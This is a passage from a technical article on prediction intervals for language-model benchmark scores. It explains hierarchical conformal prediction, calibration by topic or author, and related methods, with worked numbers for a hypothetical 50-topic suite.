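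Items can also correlate across models because models differ in ability, which is irrelevant to a single model's error bar. Strong models tend to get two items right and weak models tend to get both wrong, even if the items have nothing else in common. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found an average rank correlation of 0.64 between the tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 0.48 after adjusting for model size. The model under test has one fixed level of ability, which its forecast should already reflect, so an evaluator has to remove the covariance that comes from differences in ability.

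Li and colleagues did so with a statistical model that gives each AI model an ability and each item a difficulty. The remaining correlations averaged between 0.002 and 0.011, and only 0.2% to 2.1% of pairs were above 0.20 on an adjusted scale. Li and colleagues suggest that these pairs probably share templates or topics. Clustering can still matter when the average correlation is close to zero. The suite's correlation of 0.1 within topics averages only 0.0019 over all pairs, yet it nearly triples the variance of the score.

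In the estimation problems that Fortuna and Bertalanič studied, different models' average errors on the same item had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69, even after adjusting for a common tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. At a correlation of 0.65, knowing one model's error on an item would narrow a normal prediction interval for another model's error by about a quarter. But a covariance computed across models measures deviations from each item's average, so it leaves out whatever makes an item or a whole topic hard for every model. This covariance therefore suits forecasts that already use other models' results on the same items. The evaluator would first have to run those models on any newly written item.

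A simpler option is to assume the same correlation for all pairs of items within a topic and none between topics. This leaves only one number to estimate, and 50 topics are enough to estimate it, but it ignores differences between topics and correlations between related ones.

### What an evaluator could keep

Dividing each error by its predicted standard deviation is useful even without full whitening. On the suite, the ±21-point interval for a topic's accuracy, calibrated on old topics, covers only about 80% of new ones. The errors have a standard deviation of 13 points for old topics and 16.5 for new ones. Dividing by these values widens the interval for a new topic to ±27 points and restores coverage to about 90%, assuming roughly normal errors. The correction depends on the estimate of 16.5, which fifty topics determine to within about 10%. Underestimating it by 10% would lower coverage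 to 86%, and overestimating it by 10% would raise coverage to 93%.

This scaling also reduces the need to localize. Conrad and colleagues show that if cases are independent and the nonconformity values have the same 90% quantile for every input, narrowing the localizer discards data without any benefit.

The regional check is easiest to adapt to topics. Suppose the evaluator uses the 27-point interval for new topics and holds out results from eight law topics, where the forecasts miss by a root mean square of 22 points. Treating law errors as normal with that standard deviation, the evaluator predicts that 78% of further law topics will fall within 27 points of their forecasts. This prediction has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, but eight topics are too few to calibrate a separate finite 90% interval for law. An evaluator with many more law topics could calibrate one instead,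 without assuming normal errors.

If the interval is for new law topics, the held-out results must come from several topics, because 160 items from a single topic would mostly measure that topic's difficulty. The outcomes must also be averages, because the normal formula can be wrong for single items. In a topic with 61% accuracy, it would predict 86% coverage for single items, even though the set {right, wrong} always contains the result.

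## Topics or authors as the unit of calibration

An item from a new topic is not exchangeable with the suite's 1,000 items, but whole topics can still be exchangeable. If nothing known in advance distinguishes the new topic from the 50 old ones, an evaluator can compare topics instead of items, and the rank argument applies again. The calibration set then has only 50 cases instead of 1,000.

### Hierarchical exchangeability

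This requires a property that *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) calls hierarchical exchangeability. Grouped data have this property if swapping whole groups, or swapping items within a group, leaves their joint distribution unchanged. In the suite, we can swap all of topic 3 with all of topic 17, or swap two items of topic 3, without changing the joint distribution. Ordinary exchangeability would also require that we could swap an item of topic 3 with one of topic 17, which the correlation within topics rules out.

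Data of this kind arise when topics are drawn at random from a population and items are drawn at random within each topic. *An Aldous-Hoover type representation for row exchangeable arrays* (2025) shows that every infinite table with this symmetry has such a structure, in which each row has its own distribution of results and a common generator produces those distributions.

The definition counts a group's size as part of the group, so hard topics can have more items than easy ones, as long as the new topic's size arises in the same way as the other topics' sizes.

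### Hierarchical conformal prediction

The method of Lee, Barber and Willett differs from split conformal prediction only in what it splits and in the masses:

1. Divide the topics, not the items, into training topics and K calibration topics, and fit the predictor on the training topics.
2. Compute the nonconformity value of every item in the calibration topics.
3. Give each calibration topic a mass of 1/(K + 1) and divide it equally among the topic's items. Put the remaining 1/(K + 1) at infinity.
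4. Take the (1 − α)-quantile q of this distribution, and report every outcome whose nonconformity value is at most q.

If topic k has Nₖ items, the threshold is

q = Quantile₁₋α ( mass 1/((K + 1)Nₖ) at each item of topic k, and mass 1/(K + 1) at +∞ )

If the predictor is fitted on other data, all 50 topics of the suite are available for calibration. Each item then has a mass of 1/1,020, and q is the 918th smallest value. Ordinary conformal prediction would use the 901st, which guarantees only 88.3% coverage for an item from a new topic of 20 items. The two methods can differ much more when topics vary in size, because calibrating by topic gives a topic of 60 items the same total weight as a topic of 10.

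The new item is equally likely to come from any of the 51 topics, and to be any item within its topic. If the evaluator could see all 51 topics in full and gave each a mass of 1/51, the new item's value would therefore lie at or below the 90% quantile of the whole collection with probability at least 90%. The evaluator has no results from the new topic, so the method places that topic's whole mass at infinity. This cannot lower the quantile, so the probability is still at least 90%.

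If no two topics share a nonconformity value, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 2/(K + 1), or 93.9% for 50 topics at α = 0.1. One 1/(K + 1) term comes from moving the new topic's mass to infinity. The other allows for a topic whose items all have the same value, which makes the distribution jump by that topic's entire mass.

The interval is finite only if the mass at infinity is no more than α. This takes at least 9 calibration topics for a 90% interval and 19 for a 95% interval, however many items each topic holds. Eight topics of a million items each have a total mass of 8/9, or 88.9%, so the 90% interval is infinite. Just above the minimum, the interval is finite but usually too wide, because q has to be an extreme quantile of the observed values:

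| Calibration topics | Quantile level among observed values, 90% interval | The same, 95% interval | Upper bound on coverage, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | Infinite | 100% |
| 10 | 99.0% | Infinite | 100% |
| 19 | 94.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 93.6% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| 50 | 91.8% | 96.9% | 93.9% |

With nine topics of 20 items, q is the largest of all 180 values. Coverage is then exactly 90% if all items in a topic have the same value, and 99.4% if the items are independent. The method has to be safe in both cases, and it does not test which one applies.

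### The methods of Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas

Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, had already proposed four ways to predict an item from a new group:

- *Subsampling once* draws one item at random from each topic and discards the rest. The items drawn are exchangeable with the new one, so ordinary conformal prediction applies.
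- *Repeated subsampling* does this many times and averages the results.
- *Pooling CDFs* averages the distributions of values within the topics and takes a quantile of the average, with no mass at infinity.
- *Double conformal* makes an interval within each topic and then combines the intervals across topics, allowing half the miss rate at each step.

Subsampling once discards most of the data, and the interval depends heavily on the random draw. When Dunn and colleagues ran single subsampling 1,000 times on one simulated data set of 100 groups, the upper end of the 90% interval ranged from 1.6 to 3.6. When they used repeated subsampling instead, the upper end stayed between 2.4 and 2.7. Double conformal is safe, but it needs at least 39 topics with at least 39 items each for a two-sided 90% interval, so it would always report the full range on the suite.

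Dunn and colleagues proved that a 90% interval from repeated subsampling has guaranteed coverage of only 80%, and that coverage from pooling CDFs approaches 90% as the number of groups grows. Lee, Barber and Willett improved both results by showing that the two methods are versions of their own, hierarchical conformal prediction. Repeated subsampling is hierarchical conformal prediction on resampled data, so it has the full 90% coverage under hierarchical exchangeability. Pooling CDFs is the same method with a slightly higher miss rate, and its coverage with K groups is at least 90% × K/(K + 1), which is 88.2% for 50 topics and 81% for nine.

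They also compared the methods in 500 simulated trials with a target of 80%. Half the groups went to training, and the errors of two items in the same group had a correlation of 0.5:

| Method | 10 calibration groups of 2: coverage, width | 50 calibration groups of 5: coverage, width |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical conformal | 85.5%, 5.42 | 81.3%, 3.84 |
| Pooling CDFs | 76.6%, 4.36 | 79.5%, 3.69 |
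| Subsampling once | 81.8%, 4.82 | 80.5%, 3.85 |
| Double conformal | 89.4%, 5.75 | 96.3%, 6.34 |

With 50 groups, the hierarchical intervals were on average almost exactly as wide as those from subsampling once, but their realized coverage varied less across trials. Its standard deviation, calculated from the published standard errors, was about 3 percentage points, compared with nearly 6 for subsampling once.

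### Coverage within a new topic

The 90% coverage is an average over new topics, so the interval may cover nearly every item in one topic and far fewer in another. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) shows that coverage cannot in general be guaranteed within each environment (its term for a group), though approximate versions of the guarantee can hold.

Lee, Barber and Willett offer a partial remedy, HCP², for groups whose items are independent repeated measurements with the same features. It limits the average squared miss rate across groups to α². With α = 0.1, this lowers the maximum share of new groups that could have a miss rate above 30% from a third under the ordinary guarantee to a ninth. The method pairs items from the same group and uses the smaller nonconformity value in each pair. That value exceeds a threshold only when both values do, which happens with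 probability equal to the group's squared miss rate.

For α = 0.1, HCP² needs the 99% quantile, which requires at least 99 groups with two or more measurements. The suite has only 50 topics, so the interval would be infinite. Where there are enough groups, how much HCP² widens the intervals depends on how well the nonconformity function already adapts to each group. In a simulation of chaotic weather with an 80% target, it widened the intervals by 6% for near-term forecasts and more than doubled their width for forecasts ten times as far ahead.

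### A topic's accuracy as the outcome

Calibrating on topics still gives the uninformative set {right, wrong} for a single item with a forecast of 0.75. It is more useful to predict the new topic's accuracy over 20 items. Each of the 50 old topics then supplies one number, and ordinary conformal prediction applies to those numbers.

This target also needs weaker assumptions. Wang, Li and Yu (2024), in *Conformal causal inference for cluster randomized trials*, predict treatment effects in trials that assign whole clusters of patients to a treatment. To predict the average effect in a new cluster, they assume that the clusters are random draws from one population. They also assume exchangeability within clusters, but only when predicting effects for individual patients. Similarly, the items of a topic can share passages or follow a fixed order without affecting an interval for the topic's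 accuracy, provided every topic has the same structure.

The simplest interval needs no predictor. It runs from the second lowest to the second highest of the 50 accuracies, following a theorem of Dunn and colleagues for a 90% interval. If the new topic is exchangeable with the old ones and there are no ties, its accuracy is equally likely to fall into any of the 51 gaps that the 50 values create, counting the two open ends. The range contains 47 of these gaps, so it covers the new accuracy with probability 47/51, or 92.2%. The range from the third lowest to the third highest would cover it with probability only 45/51, or 88.2%. This two-sided form requires at least 19 topics at 90%, because even the range from lowest to highest excludes the open gap at each end. Nine topics are enough for an interval built from absolute forecast errors.

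Accuracies over 20 items are multiples of 5 points, so some will tie. Ties can only raise the coverage, because the range includes its endpoints. If the underlying accuracies follow the beta distribution from the hierarchical model, with a correlation of 0.1, the range would typically run from about 40% to 100% and cover about 95% of new topics.

Realized coverage depends on which 50 topics the designers drew. If the topics are independent and there are no ties, it has a standard deviation of 3.7 points and about a 5% chance of being below 85%.

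Some users only need a lower limit. They can use the fifth-lowest of the 50 topic accuracies, which the new topic's accuracy exceeds with probability 46/51, or 90.2%. On the suite, this limit would be around 55%.

### Why ±27 points and ±3.8 points are both right

The observed accuracies have a standard deviation of 16.5 points. By a normal approximation, a 90% prediction interval for a new topic extends 1.645 × 16.5, or about 27 points, either side of 75%, so it runs from 48% to the maximum of 100%. The 90% confidence interval for the population mean extends only 1.645 × 16.5/√50, or 3.8 points, either side. Clustered standard errors give the same result.

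The two numbers differ by a factor of √50, about 7, because one applies to the average over 50 topics and the other to a single topic. A company that will use the model on a broad mix of topics wants to know its average accuracy, and the differences between topics largely cancel over 50 of them. A firm that wants to use it for tax law, which the suite does not include, faces the full variation of a single topic. Wang, Li and Yu draw the same distinction for trials. Their prediction intervals describe how much effects vary between clusters, and they say the intervals are not meant to replace a confidence interval for the average effect.

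Quadrupling the number of topics to 200 halves the confidence interval to ±1.9 points but leaves the prediction interval at ±27. The prediction interval for a new topic would be about ±23 points even if that topic had unlimited items, because underlying accuracy varies between topics with a standard deviation of 13.7 points.

A better forecast narrows the prediction interval. If an older model's results explained half of the variance in underlying accuracy between topics, the interval would shrink from 27 to about 22 points. The evaluator has to fit the forecast on topics outside the calibration set, using only information that will be available for a new topic.

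Lee, Barber and Willett leave open whether a study should have many small groups or a few large ones. For the suite's budget of 1,000 items, the answer depends on the target:

| Topics × items per topic | Half-width for the population mean | Half-width for a new topic's accuracy over as many items |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × 50 | 5.5 points | 25 points |
| 50 × 20 | 3.8 points | 27 points |
| 200 × 5 | 2.7 points | 38 points |

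Many small topics give the best estimate of the mean, but each topic's accuracy is very noisy. The last column also shows why old and new topics need similar numbers of items. If the evaluator calibrates on topics of 20 items and tests a new topic with five, the ±27-point interval covers the new topic's accuracy about 77% of the time.

### A new topic with a few results already in

An evaluator may already have a few graded results from the new topic. Hierarchical conformal prediction does not use them, and there may be too few to give a finite interval on their own. Adding them to the calibration set as a 51st topic would break the symmetry between topics, because the number of results so far depends on when the evaluator looked, while the sizes of the old topics were set differently.

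Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, solve this by borrowing a size. With o results in hand, the version in their experiments works as follows:

1. Among the old topics with more than o items, select those whose sizes are closest to o, up to half of all old topics. Fit a general predictor on the topics not selected.
2. Pick one selected topic at random as the donor. Treat the new topic as if it had the donor's size, and drop the donor from the calibration set.
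3. In the new topic and in each remaining selected topic, use the first o/2 results, rounded down, to adjust the predictor to that topic. Compute nonconformity values for the other results.
4. Give each of these topics the same mass and divide it among the results not used for adjustment. In the new topic, the shares of results that do not exist yet go to infinity.

Suppose people have rated 10 answers on a new topic and the suite supplies the old topics. The method selects 25 old topics and makes one the donor. The other 24 and the new topic each get 1/25 of the mass. The new topic counts as having 20 items. The method uses five of the rated items to adjust the predictor and five for calibration. The other ten are still missing, so the mass at infinity is 10/15 of the new topic's 1/25, or 2.7%. Hierarchical conformal prediction with 25 calibration topics would put 3.8% there. Mallick and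 colleagues point out that the method doesn't need a donor if the evaluator knows the new topic's final size.

The guarantee of at least 90% coverage depends on three assumptions. The topics must be exchangeable apart from their sizes, the sizes must carry no information about the topics, and results within a topic must be independent draws from that topic's distribution. The last two are stricter than any assumption in the original method.

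In simulations with 20 old groups of 21 items, the original method had ten calibration groups, so its 95% intervals were always infinite. The new method's intervals became finite once it had 14 results from the new group. At a 90% target, 20 results from the new group cut the average width from 33.5 to 13.6, with 89.3% coverage. These results were informative because differences between groups were much larger than differences within them. On the suite, differences within groups are larger, so ten right-or-wrong results would at best narrow the interval for a new topic's accuracy over its next 20 items from ±27 to about ±22 points.

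Mallick and colleagues also predicted the incomes of recent immigrants in Californian census areas. Each of their 1,000 trials used 20 old areas and one new area. With 20 incomes from the new area, their 90% intervals were $174,906 wide on average and covered 93.8% of incomes, while the original method's intervals were $531,277 wide and covered 98.3%.

Pooling CDFs, which uses no data from the new area, gave intervals only $152,895 wide with 88.2% coverage, so most of that gap does not come from the 20 incomes. With ten calibration areas, the original method has to use the 99% quantile of the errors, which is large because incomes have a long upper tail. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much calibrating on only ten groups widens the intervals than of how much a few local results help.

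Like Hore and Barber's random centre, the random donor makes the interval depend partly on chance. Mallick and colleagues describe a version that averages over all possible donors. To keep the guarantee, this version must use the 95% quantile for a 90% interval, so the interval can be much wider.

### When the new topic is not a random draw

All these methods assume that the new topic could just as well have been one of the old ones, but benchmark designers rarely draw topics at random. They tend to pick subjects with clear answers and available experts, and users may ask about topics the designers left out. If such topics are 10 points harder on average, the ±27-point interval covers about 84% of them instead of 90%. If they are 20 points harder, it covers about 67%. A shift affects the confidence interval more. With a 10-point shift, the ±3.8-point interval almost never contains the mean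 of the new topics.

Designers can make the exchangeability assumption true by choosing topics at random. If they list 400 candidate topics and randomly select 50, a topic drawn at random from the other 350 is exchangeable with those 50, however much the topics differ. The guarantee then covers topics drawn at random from the list, but not topics missing from the list or a particular topic that a user picks because it looks difficult.

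Topic size can be related to difficulty, for instance if designers keep writing items on a topic until current models fail some of them. The original method allows for this, but the generalization does not. *Conditional Predictive Inference for General Structured Data with Group Symmetries* (2026) doesn't either, because it assumes that the sizes are independent of the data. Its method aims for approximately correct coverage conditional on features and extends *SymmPI* (2023), a general method for data with known symmetries.

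Mallick and colleagues tested how much the violation matters by making group size correlate with the group's average outcome. The lowest coverage was 89.1%, at a correlation of 0.75 and with 20 results from the new group. That is within one standard error of the 90% target, so the test shows no clear loss of coverage, but they tested only one kind of dependence.

When the new topic clearly differs from the old ones, a few results from it help more than any reweighting of the old results. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* uses limited information from the new environment to resize its prediction sets, and reports that the same step makes hierarchical conformal sets notably smaller. It also finds that a leave-one-out method tends to give smaller sets than a split into training and calibration environments when there are few environments, but the split does better when there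 are many.

### Authors who write across topics

If each author writes a single topic, calibrating on topics accounts for dependence within both topics and authors. If ten authors write five topics each, topics by the same author may resemble one another, so the author becomes the unit of calibration. That leaves only ten calibration groups, and a 90% interval for a topic by a new author has to use the largest of the 50 errors.

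Often neither grouping contains the other. Suppose 20 authors each write one item for each of 50 topics. Swapping two items within topic 3 changes the joint distribution because it separates each item from the others by the same author, so the data are no longer hierarchically exchangeable. If the same 20 authors also write the items for the new topic, the topic averages are still exchangeable and the 47/51 result still holds.

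Row-column exchangeability, which *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) reviews, fits such a table. It means that reordering whole rows or whole columns leaves the joint distribution unchanged. In *Conformal Prediction for Dyadic Regression Under Complex Missingness*, Lunde, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that the rank argument holds even when only some reorderings leave the distribution unchanged, as long as those reorderings can move any case to any other case's position. Reordering rows and columns can move any cell to any other cell's position, so an evaluator can hide one cell at random and calibrate on the other 999, despite the dependence along rows and columns.

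The same theorem gives intervals for new topics and new authors, although this application is our own. Picture the table with the new row or column already filled in. The new item is equally likely to be any cell of the larger table, and the evaluator puts the mass of every unobserved cell at infinity:

| New item | Cells in the larger table | Mass at infinity | Threshold for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
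| New topic, known author | 1,020 | 2.0% | 918th of 1,000 values |
| Known topic, new author | 1,050 | 4.8% | 945th |
| New topic, new author | 1,071 | 6.6% | 964th |

With 50 topics, a finite 90% interval for a new topic by a new author requires at least 12 authors. With a single author, more than half of the mass is at infinity, so no number of topics can make the interval finite. This matches the earlier result for the standard error when the whole suite shares an effect.

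Real benchmarks seldom have a full table, because most authors write on only a few topics. Lunde and colleagues allow for gaps, though they work mainly with networks, where rows and columns stand for the same objects, such as trading countries. Their guarantee holds at any sample size for a pair that enters the data in the same way as the calibration pairs, even if the chance of entering depends on the outcome.

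For pairs known to be missing, they have only a large-sample result, which requires estimating how likely each pair was to be observed and allows only a limited number of missing pairs. This case is also harder for a benchmark, because authors mostly write about subjects they know, so the combinations that never occur probably differ from those that do.

Lunde and colleagues also propose a method that ranks each value within its row and within its column, then combines the two ranks. This compares each value mainly with others that share its topic or author. Coverage is still at least 90%, and in their simulations the prediction sets were often smaller than those from ordinary split conformal prediction.
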